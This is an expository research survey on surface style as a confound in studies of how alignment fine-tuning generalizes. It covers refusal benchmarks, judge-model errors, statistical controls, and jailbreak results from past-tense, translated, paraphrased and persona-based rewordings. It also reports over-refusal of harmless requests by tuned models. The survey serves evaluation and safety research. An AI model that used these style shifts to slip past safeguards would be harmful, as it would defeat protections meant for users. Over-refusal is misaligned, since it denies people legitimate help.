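# Surface style as a confound in studies of how alignment fine-tuning generalizes

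## What alignment fine-tuning is and how its reach is tested

Alignment fine-tuning is training after pretraining that shapes how a language model behaves, including which requests it refuses and how it answers the rest. Developers cannot write a training example for every request that users will send, so they rely on the model generalizing to requests that were not in the training data. Researchers have mostly tested this generalization by changing the content of requests, meaning what a request asks for and the purpose it would serve. Every request also has a surface style, meaning its wording, tense, register, dialect, language, formatting or encoding, to the extent that these can vary without changing the content.

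Surface style can be a confound in tests of how alignment fine-tuning generalizes. A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study, so researchers can't tell which of them caused a result. If the harmful requests in the training data share both a topic and a style, a model may learn to refuse the topic, the style, or a mixture of the two. A test that changes both at once, or that uses plain wording throughout, will not show which one the model learned.

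### The stages of tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Developers usually train it to do so in three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with target answers and adjusts the model so that those answers become more probable. For harmful prompts the target is a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

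L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful query, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless query, helpful answer)

Here ℓ is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two kinds of example. The formula doesn't specify which feature of a harmful query should trigger a refusal. Refusing based on any feature that separates the harmful queries from the harmless ones in the data will lower the loss, whether that feature is the purpose of the request or a word that happens to recur in the harmful queries.

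Preference training follows supervised tuning. The developer takes a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt and trains the model to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the harmless prompts supply pairs in which the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request. Most of the harmful prompts supply no pair because the model never complies with them after supervised tuning, so there is no bad answer to reject.

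In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Few developers publish the data they use in these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data used to train its Olmo 3 Instruct models. About 110,000 of the roughly 2.15 million prompts for supervised tuning, or about 5%, came from three safety datasets. Safety data made up about 10% of the preference data. The reinforcement learning stage used general chat, mathematics and code.

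That modest share goes with a large change in behaviour. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put 440 unsafe requests to the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the model after supervised tuning to 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate, and the final model stood at 3.9%. (The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61%. An answer counts as unsafe only if it gives real help, and a base model may just fail to give any.)

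Supervised tuning alone can also make a model refuse too many harmless prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, a model tuned on the smaller of two supervised datasets refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Preference training cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The study concludes that the supervised stage teaches a model how to refuse and the preference stage teaches it when to refuse. The Olmo figures fit this account only loosely, since there the preference stage made the model slightly less safe. The effect of preference training probably depends heavily on which pairs the developer chooses.

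### Why refusal is the usual measure

Alignment fine-tuning shapes refusal, tone, honesty and the length of answers, among other things. Researchers measure refusal most, partly because it is easy to recognise and partly because developers have trained for it so directly. It is also a convenient dependent variable when models are trained to choose between only two responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent.

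For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to rewarding the safety of the output. The reward for an answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a high one. A researcher who only counts apologies would misread such an answer. The better benchmarks classify answers by what they provide. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 440 requests above, counts an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even when it opens with an apology, and counts everything else as refusal.

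### The standard test

A typical test starts from a fixed set of harmful requests. Many studies use AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023. Another set, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), contains 510 harmful behaviours, 200 of them modelled on AdvBench and similar sets. The researcher sends the requests to a model, either unchanged or altered into jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a tuned model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complied. In HarmBench, an attempt counts as compliance even if the answer is wrong, because the aim is to measure the safeguard separately from the model's competence.

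These studies need a way to decide whether an answer complies with a request. Earlier studies searched answers for stock refusal phrases, but this method was fragile. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length of the generated answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Most researchers now use a judge model, a language model that labels the answers of other models. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels to check such judges and found that small models fine-tuned on enough of these labels agreed with people over 80% of the time. Judges that agree with people on ordinary answers may still disagree with them on unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which judge models did no better than chance, on average, under adversarial test conditions.

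A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with 200 harmful contrasts. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. Researchers can use both kinds of prompt to compute selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, which is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. More recently, *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, reports SORRY-Bench and XSTest results side by side to account for indiscriminate refusal.

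Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that these sets usually contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Differences of a few percentage points between two models, or between two wordings of a request, could therefore often be due to chance.

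The sets are also narrow in style, which matters more here. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as repetitive in structure and straightforward in content, and safety prompts in general as short, single-turn and in English. Every harmful prompt in AdvBench is a command, as Xie and colleagues point out, whereas every prompt in XSTest is a one-sentence question. If a researcher takes the harmful requests from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest, grammatical mood therefore separates the two sets as completely as harm does. Using XSTest's harmful contrast prompts instead avoids this problem, because they are also questions.

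Testing a model with only one phrasing of each request can miss unsafe behavior. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, using the original wording and four rewordings of each, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests it had handled safely in the original wording drew an unsafe answer in at least one rewording. No single type of rewording was the most dangerous for every model. When the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, the safety label never changed, so chance variation in the output is an unlikely explanation. Rewording XSTest's harmless prompts in the same ways also produced new refusals on 6% to 18% of them.

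### Style shift and content shift

In this setting, generalization means how a model behaves on inputs that were not in its alignment fine-tuning data. Researchers need to check for overlap between the test and training data. For example, 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests were also in the training data for *PsychoSafe*, which excludes them from its main results. A style counts as new here if the alignment fine-tuning did not include it, even if the base model saw many examples in pretraining, as it would have with slang, verse and French.

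An input can be new in content, in surface style, or in both, which gives four cases:

| | Style seen in tuning | New style |
|---|---|---|
| **Content seen in tuning** | Familiar case | Style shift |
| **New content** | Content shift | Both shifts at once |

Test prompts can differ from the training data in surface style only (a style shift), in content only (a content shift), or in both. Studies that report how well refusal "generalizes" have often tested just one of these three cases.

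Suppose two models have gone through the same alignment fine-tuning on harmful requests in plain English. The first has learned to refuse any request that contains a hazard word, such as a word for a weapon or a crime. The second has learned to recognise that a request would cause harm. A researcher gives both models 100 harmful requests in plain English on topics absent from the tuning data, and then 100 requests on familiar topics in unfamiliar wording.

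| Refusals out of 100 (invented figures) | Hazard-word model | Harm-recognising model |
|---|---|---|
| New topics, plain wording | 95 | 95 |
| Familiar topics, unfamiliar wording | 20 | 90 |

Testing on new topics does not distinguish the two models. People who ask plainly for something harmful nearly always name it, so the hazard words also appear in the new topics, and the first model answers correctly by relying on them. Only changing the wording reveals a difference between the models, and that difference is far larger than sampling error.

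A harmless set like XSTest would also help, since the first model would refuse the question about the Python process. But that result would show only that hazard words are enough to cause a refusal. Testing whether a refusal depends on those words requires harmful requests that don't contain them.

Now suppose that the researcher runs only one test, with new topics in unfamiliar wording, and some model refuses 25 of 100. The hazard-word model could produce that figure. So could a model that had memorised the topics in its tuning data, recognised them in any wording, and had nothing to go on elsewhere. Writing R(content, style) for the refusal rate in each cell of the first table, the researcher has measured the left-hand side of

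R(seen, seen) − R(new, new) = [R(seen, seen) − R(seen, new)] + [R(seen, new) − R(new, new)]

The first bracket is what the model loses from the new style alone, and the second is what it loses from the new content once the style has changed. A single measured total is compatible with any split between the two, which is the confound in its simplest form. Separating them requires measuring the missing cells.

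Real models are unlikely to match either invented model exactly, but there is evidence that some behave partly like the hazard-word model. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals they saw to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Xue and colleagues tested this idea by removing the harmful part of harmful training requests and keeping the rest of the wording, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it lawfully. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of these harmless requests before safety tuning and 71% after it, even though ordinary helpful answers had four fifths of the weight in the training objective. Refusals fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the requests further from the originals.

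That fall can't be attributed to wording alone, because the most distant versions also dropped objects and actions that the originals had mentioned. Content changed along with style, so the experiment contains a small instance of the confound. The explanation in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is similarly ambiguous. It attributes the spread of refusal during tuning to similarity between prompts, but prompts can be similar in what they ask or in how they ask it, and one overall measure of similarity does not separate the two.

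Safety benchmarks also mix style with content. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split 2,134 benchmark requests into a core intent and a phrase that only sets the form of the answer, such as an instruction to make a list. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. A published attack success rate can therefore include an effect of style that the benchmark was not meant to measure.

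### Kinds of surface style

The styles that researchers have tried range from slight changes of grammar to text that a reader must decode. In rough order of their distance from ordinary prose, they are:

1. Grammatical form, such as a question in place of a command, or the past tense in place of the present.
2. Register and spelling, including slang, technical terms and misspellings.
3. Formatting and literary form, such as a list or a poem.
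4. Dialect.
5. Another language, or a mixture of two. High-resource languages, those with much text in the training data, are nearer than low-resource ones, which have little.
6. Encodings and ciphers, in which numbers or shifted letters replace the text.

The order reflects a human reader's sense of distance. A model may well have seen far more text in French than in some English dialects.

Rewording or translating a request may change its content as well as its style. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to check whether their rewordings kept the original intent. It passed 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the versions that recast the request as an indirect or hypothetical question. SORRY-Bench counts persuasion techniques among its 20 "linguistic mutations", alongside slang and translation, but an appeal to logic or authority changes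 more than the wording because it gives the model a reason to comply.

The same doubt is stronger for personas, the characters that a prompt or training leads a model to speak as. A persona changes vocabulary and tone, which belong to style, but it usually also adds a speaker, a setting and a purpose for the answer. Purpose is part of content, since asking for a threat for a villain to deliver on stage is a different request from asking for one to post to a neighbour. A persona prompt may also include an instruction to stay in character, which can conflict with the model's training to refuse however the request is worded.

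## What must be true before a style failure shows shallow learning

Researchers often argue that a model's tuning is shallow because its behavior changes with the style of the request. If the model refuses a harmful request in plain English but complies with the same request in another style, they conclude that tuning taught it to react to surface form and not to harm. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, uses this kind of reasoning when it describes tuned models as vulnerable to shallow cues.

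The refusal and the compliance can't support that conclusion alone. The argument also assumes that:

1. The two versions have the same content, and that content is harmful.
2. The model understood both versions.
3. The judge labelled both answers correctly.
4. The difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. The researcher gave the plain version as many attempts as the restyled one.
6. The restyled prompt contains no extra instruction that explains the compliance.

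If any of these assumptions is false, attack success rates can still be the same as if the tuning were shallow.

### Content and comprehension

If a rewording weakens the original request, a model that answers it may be responding correctly to the change in content. Researchers can control for this by checking whether each rewording keeps the original intent, as Zhou and colleagues did, and repeating the analysis on only those that do. The rater that checks intent should preferably be different from the judge that scores the answers, since a single blind spot could otherwise distort both measurements.

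The original request has to be harmful too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Some only asked how paid adult websites work or how to do well on dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly called for an answer that would violate OpenAI's policy. The tested models complied with 31% to 52% of all 160 prompts as written. Restyling prompts like these is a poor test of whether a model recognises harm in a new style.

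Researchers most need to check whether a model understood a restyled request when its answer is useless, because detailed, correct help is already strong evidence that it did. Benchmarks such as HarmBench count wrong answers as compliance, so a confused reply can raise the attack success rate. Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer than it is. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that weak proficiency in African languages may lead researchers to overestimate models' ability to refuse. A simple control is to send harmless requests of similar difficulty in the same style and check whether the answers are correct.

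### Errors in judging

A judge model that makes mistakes equally often in every style is a nuisance. One whose mistakes depend on style can create a style effect where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. If α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

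reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in prose and 10% in verse. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in both, but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in prose and 12% of those in verse. The reported rates are then 10.8% for prose and 19.8% for verse, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge's extra false flags on verse. Checking the judge's overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In an example from the same paper, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems with the same true rate of 50%, yet the expected reported rates are 60% and 46%.

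Style affects how safety judges label answers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite other models' answers as stories while keeping their meaning. The share of harmful answers that three safety judges missed then rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points, although human labels hardly changed. If models answer literary requests in a literary style, judges like these will probably undercount the failures.

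Guard models are classifiers that developers run alongside a chat model to catch harmful prompts and answers, and researchers also use some of them as judges. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train guards. In one of them, WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard can do well on such data by treating the phrases of refusal as a sign of safety, even though an answer can apologise and still provide the harmful help.

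To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful answers without changing the harmful text. They tried three such sentences at the start of each answer. For 37.7% of the harmful answers, at least one of them changed the verdict of WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences that contained no refusal did so for only 0.7%. On a second test set, with the sentence at the end of the answer, the figure for refusal sentences reached 59.4%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, showed the same weakness, mostly to a lesser degree. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe answers, including explanations of the harm and offers of other help, were affected hardly more by refusal sentences than by control sentences. Those two guards also differ from WildGuard in other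 ways, so the comparison only suggests that the training data is the cause.

The guard has the same confound of style and content, because refusal wording and harmlessness varied together in its training data. This could easily distort a style test. If a model gives the same help to plain and slang requests but apologises first only for the plain ones, the guard may label its answers to plain requests safe and its answers to slang requests harmful. An apology also swayed most of the general-purpose language models tested as judges in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), and those that agreed more closely with human labels were not always more resistant. Researchers should therefore have people label a sample of answers from every style in the study, and report the judge's agreement with those labels separately for each style.

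### Chance, repeated search and added instructions

Even an identical prompt can get different labels. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each, at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance, and the label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Small numerical differences between runs can alter the text, and the judge was also inconsistent. For one model, it gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts whose five answers were exactly the same. At temperature 1, where the model samples more freely, the label changed for 13% to 24% of prompts.

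A study that sends each version once could mistake variation between runs for an effect of style. As a control, the researcher measures the noise floor by sending the original wording as many times as there are styles and counting how often the label changes.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

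1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 sampled answers per request and its rival got one. They also sent the 160 prompts described above, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, with a different judge. Repeated attempts also matter in work on the past tense, and optimised search matters in work on dialects. In both cases, the plain version of a request needs the same number of attempts before success can be attributed to the style.

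Unusual styles also tend to come with instructions, such as to decode a message or answer in verse, and the model may comply because of the instruction rather than the style. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier studies of reworded requests often asked the tested model to do the rewording itself, which makes it hard to separate its ability to reword from its willingness to refuse. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the restyled prompts in advance, without extra instructions. If a style needs an instruction, the plain version of the prompt should include the same one.

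### A study with most of the controls

The study by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. They fixed the four rewordings of their 370 requests in advance: the paraphrase, the Chinese translation, an English version with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received identical text and ran at temperature 0.

A Claude model judged all the answers, and none of the five tested models came from Claude's developer. One person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on whether an answer was unsafe was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixed form, so the judge was only a little less reliable outside English. The researchers also ran a search for stock phrases, which labelled under 1% of answers unsafe.

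On average across the five models, 12.4% of answers were unsafe in the original wording, and the rate for each rewording was between 7.9% and 12.5%. The table gives the results by model and the average, which is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unsafe in original form (%) | Average of five forms (%) | Unsafe in any form (%) | Safe in original, unsafe in another form (%) | Harmless requests newly refused (%) |
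|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The researchers tested each rewording in each model against the original, 20 tests in all. Only one showed a significant increase in unsafe answers: GPT-4o-mini gave 28 unsafe answers in the original English and 50 in Chinese. Since the same 370 requests appear in both conditions, the test can set aside every request whose label stayed the same. Of the remaining 26, 24 became unsafe in Chinese and 2 became safe. If language made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

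p = 2 · [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + C(26,2)] / 2²⁶ = 2 · (1 + 26 + 325) / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.00001

Multiplying by 20, to allow for the number of tests, gives about 0.0002. The pairing matters because a standard test that treated 28 out of 370 and 50 out of 370 as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.008, or 0.17 after the same correction, which is not significant.

Five of the other tests showed significant decreases. For example, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe answers fell from 70 to 25 when the questions were made indirect. Part of that fall may come from lost content, because this rewording failed the intent check most often. DeepSeek-V3 had also written the indirect questions, which makes its result harder to interpret. The 14 non-significant tests don't establish that rewording had no effect, because a typical test had only 26 changed labels and could reliably detect only a very uneven split.

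The average estimates how often a model gives an unsafe answer when a request is put in one of the five forms at random. The "any form" column gives the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one form. It is the better guide to what a persistent user could obtain and to whether refusal depends on style at all. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, every rewording had a lower unsafe rate than the original, so the average was also lower. But the "any form" rate was almost twice the original rate, because different requests failed in different forms.

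The union of failures can only grow as the researcher adds forms, so chance alone will enlarge it. The noise floor is therefore probably the most important control in the study. Zhou and colleagues measured it for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 by repeating requests. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in their text, but for both models 0 of 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, with an upper confidence limit of 1%. Under rewording, 9.2% and 6.2% did, which is strong evidence of a style effect in those two models.

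It is weaker evidence for the other three. Larsen found a floor well above zero, though with smaller models, three labels instead of two, and a judge that sampled at random. Rewording had the largest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose floor was not measured. Zhou and colleagues also argue that independent draws at the observed rates would have produced even larger unions, of 26% to 58%. That shows that failures cluster on certain requests, so content matters as well as form. But it doesn't rule out noise, which would also affect borderline requests more often than clear ones.

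The result also holds under some other checks. Excluding the rewordings that had lost their intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union only from 27.8% to 25.9%. But the range of styles is narrow, because three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation system and none was in slang, verse or cipher.

The study also shows that refusal rates alone can mislead about safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in the original wording and 7.8% in Chinese, even though its refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%. At least a third of its answers to the Chinese requests were neither refusals nor usable harmful help.

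The last column of the table shows new refusals of harmless XSTest requests, which further complicate the argument for shallow learning. They are about as common as the new unsafe answers, though the comparison is rough because the harmless and harmful sets don't match item by item. Still, if a new style simply switched refusal off, the harmless requests should have drawn fewer refusals and no new ones.

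Language models are also sensitive to form on tasks that have nothing to do with safety. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports that changing only the formatting of a prompt with a few worked examples could shift Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong when their phrasing is unexpected. Some of what looks like a failure of alignment fine-tuning may therefore come from general sensitivity to form or from scoring errors. Measuring accuracy on ordinary tasks in the same styles would help estimate how much.

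### Five accounts of what the tuning taught

If a style failure passes all these checks, shallow learning is one of at least five possible explanations, and more than one of them may be true of the same model.

The account closest to the common argument is that tuning taught the model a trigger based on words or formats, like the one in the invented hazard-word model. Xue and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it. After they tuned an uncensored Llama 3 on harmful requests and about 22,000 ordinary harmless ones, it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. A model that had learned a concept of harm would be very unlikely to do that. When they replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones that kept the innocent parts of the harmful requests, refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%, while the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.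 The training answers may also contribute, since *Refuse without Refusal* traces part of over-refusal to the formulaic refusals in such answers. If a trigger is responsible, refusal should depend on the cue, whether or not the request is harmful and however well the model understands it.

Alternatively, tuning may have taught a real concept of harm that the model applies less reliably to unfamiliar input. For example, the model might refuse when an internal harm score exceeds a threshold. A new style could lower the score of every request, pushing some harmful ones below the threshold, even though harmful requests would still score higher than comparable harmless ones. This would be mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities generalize to a kind of input but its safety training does not.

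*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) makes such a mechanism plausible. Removing one direction from the internal activations of chat models largely disabled refusal, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends the claim to other languages. But a word trigger could act through the same direction, so these results fit both accounts. If the threshold account is right, borderline requests should fail first, and refusal should decline gradually as the style becomes less familiar. Selectivity should shrink without disappearing, and lowering t should restore many of the lost refusals. Larsen found a pattern like this under repeated sampling, though not under changes of style. Labels were unstable for 89% of copyright requests, where the harm is debatable, and for none of the 15 requests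 about self-harm.

Style can also be evidence about the user. A technical register makes it more likely that the writer is a professional, and a model that uses this to judge probable intent is not learning shallowly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B's internal estimate of the user's intent while keeping the harmful requests fixed. Moving the estimate from adversarial to benign cut refusals from 98% to 62%, while random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect. The direction for benign intent was also very close to the direction for a conversational rather than hostile manner, so a change of tone could plausibly alter the inferred intent.

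The experiment's controls don't rule out the possibility that the "intent" direction partly represents the harmfulness of the request itself, which would make the result consistent with the threshold account. *User awareness in frontier models* separately supports the idea that style works as evidence of intent. It reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as an AI researcher. If the idea is right, the effect of style should shrink when both versions state credibly who is asking and why, and some styles should raise refusal, including on harmless requests.

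A fourth explanation is that the model recognises the harm, but another instruction in the prompt outweighs the refusal. Researchers call this competing objectives, because the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. They can test for it by varying the style and the added instruction separately. If the explanation is right, the model should comply about as often with plain requests as with restyled ones when both include the instruction, and it should still refuse restyled requests without it. The compliance that Zhou and colleagues found is hard to explain this way, because their translations and paraphrases added no instruction.

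Finally, refusal may be a habit of one character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a style that draws the model towards another character would also stop it from refusing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found an internal direction for a compliant persona. When they strengthened it in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. More than half of the resulting answers were degenerate, so harmful help rose by much less than refusals fell. Removing the persona direction at a late layer restored refusal to 97%, but removing a random direction did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computed the refusal but did not express it.

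But their persona was defined by compliance, so the experiment may have strengthened something more like an instruction to comply than a character. A better test would use characters with no particular attitude to rules. On this account, refusal should disappear along with the Assistant's other habits, such as its tone and caveats, but survive even a very strange style as long as the Assistant is still answering.

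## Tense and verse as hard cases

A model's failure on a restyled request is evidence of shallow learning only if the request keeps the content of the original. Two rewordings within a single language, past tense and verse, test that premise well. Researchers have reported very large rises in attack success rates for both, but the rewordings usually changed more than style. A past-tense version often asks for a different kind of answer, and a poem tends to leave out the words that made the original sound dangerous.

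### The past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and the researchers sent the rewordings to the tested model. Both the rewriter and the tested model sampled at temperature 1, so the rewordings and the answers varied. An attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. Three judges labelled the answers: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a simple rule-based check. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

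| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge (%) | Past tense, GPT-4 judge (%) | Past tense, Llama 3 judge (%) | Future tense, GPT-4 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
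| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

GPT-4o's success rate rose from 1% to 88% when judged by GPT-4, from 1% to 65% when judged by Llama 3, and from 13% to 73% on the rule-based check. The two model judges differed by 17 to 42 percentage points across the eight models. Both judges' ratings show an effect, but its estimated size depends heavily on which judge is used.

The 88% also compares 20 attempts with a direct request. If GPT-4o complied with direct requests 1% of the time, then 20 attempts at each would have succeeded for at most

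1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of them. A single past-tense attempt already succeeded for 57%. Repeated search therefore can't account for most of the effect, though it does account for the climb from 57% to 88%. That climb is itself smaller than one might expect. If every request had had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all 100 would have succeeded within 20. Twelve never did, so the content of the request still mattered.

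The past-tense rewordings worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the latter contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. They also noticed that the method worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. That points to a different explanation, that changing the tense also changed what was being requested.

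### Whether a question about the past is the same request

Rewriting a request as a question about the past can change what counts as a good answer. A question about how people baked sourdough in the 2010s has much the same answer as a request for a sourdough recipe, because the method hasn't changed. But if someone rewrites a request for a letter of complaint about a late train as a question about how passengers used to complain, the natural answer is a description instead of the letter the user wanted.

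Harmful requests for a method resemble the sourdough case. Instructions that worked a few years ago generally still work, so a user can follow them whatever the tense of the question. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) takes this view, describing past and future versions of a question about making a gun as functionally identical in their potential for misuse. The scoring in the 2024 study also supports it. The judges compared each answer with the original harmful request, so an answer was supposed to count as a success only if it fulfilled that request.

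Like the letter, many of the items requested in JailbreakBench are finished products, such as social media posts. Some of the examples that guided GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewriting turned commands to write something into questions about what other people had done. A model that answers such a question with a general account has done nothing obviously wrong. The past tense also changes who is likely to be asking, since historians, journalists and novelists ask how people committed crimes but rarely ask for a plan to commit one.

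OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, provide some evidence for this second view. With GPT-4 as the judge, 84% of the requests counted as successes against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview. With Llama 3 as the judge, the figure was 50% for both. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the supposed successes were of limited use to an attacker. For example, an answer might explain how people write a certain kind of article without supplying the article. In the published summaries of their reasoning for the successful cases, the models tended to acknowledge that the request might be harmful and then treat the historical framing as a reason to go ahead. If those summaries reflect the real process, the models noticed the harm but used the wording as evidence about the user's purpose, which is one of the rival accounts of a style failure.

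Responding to a past-tense request involves deciding whether to answer and how much detail to give. It is often reasonable to answer a question about the past, but not to include a usable recipe. A yes-or-no label merges the two decisions. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of past-tense jailbreaks on models that handle images as well as text, improves on this by having its judge also rate the severity of harm in an answer. However, its rewriter is allowed to add a historical setting as well as change the tense, so it mixes tense with framing more than the original study did.

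The future-tense results in the table are a partial control. The future-tense and past-tense versions are both questions about other people, so comparing them comes closer to isolating tense. Rewriting requests in the future tense raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 61%, so most of the effect had little to do with the past as such. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was only 5% for the future tense but 53% for the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat requests about the past as more benign.

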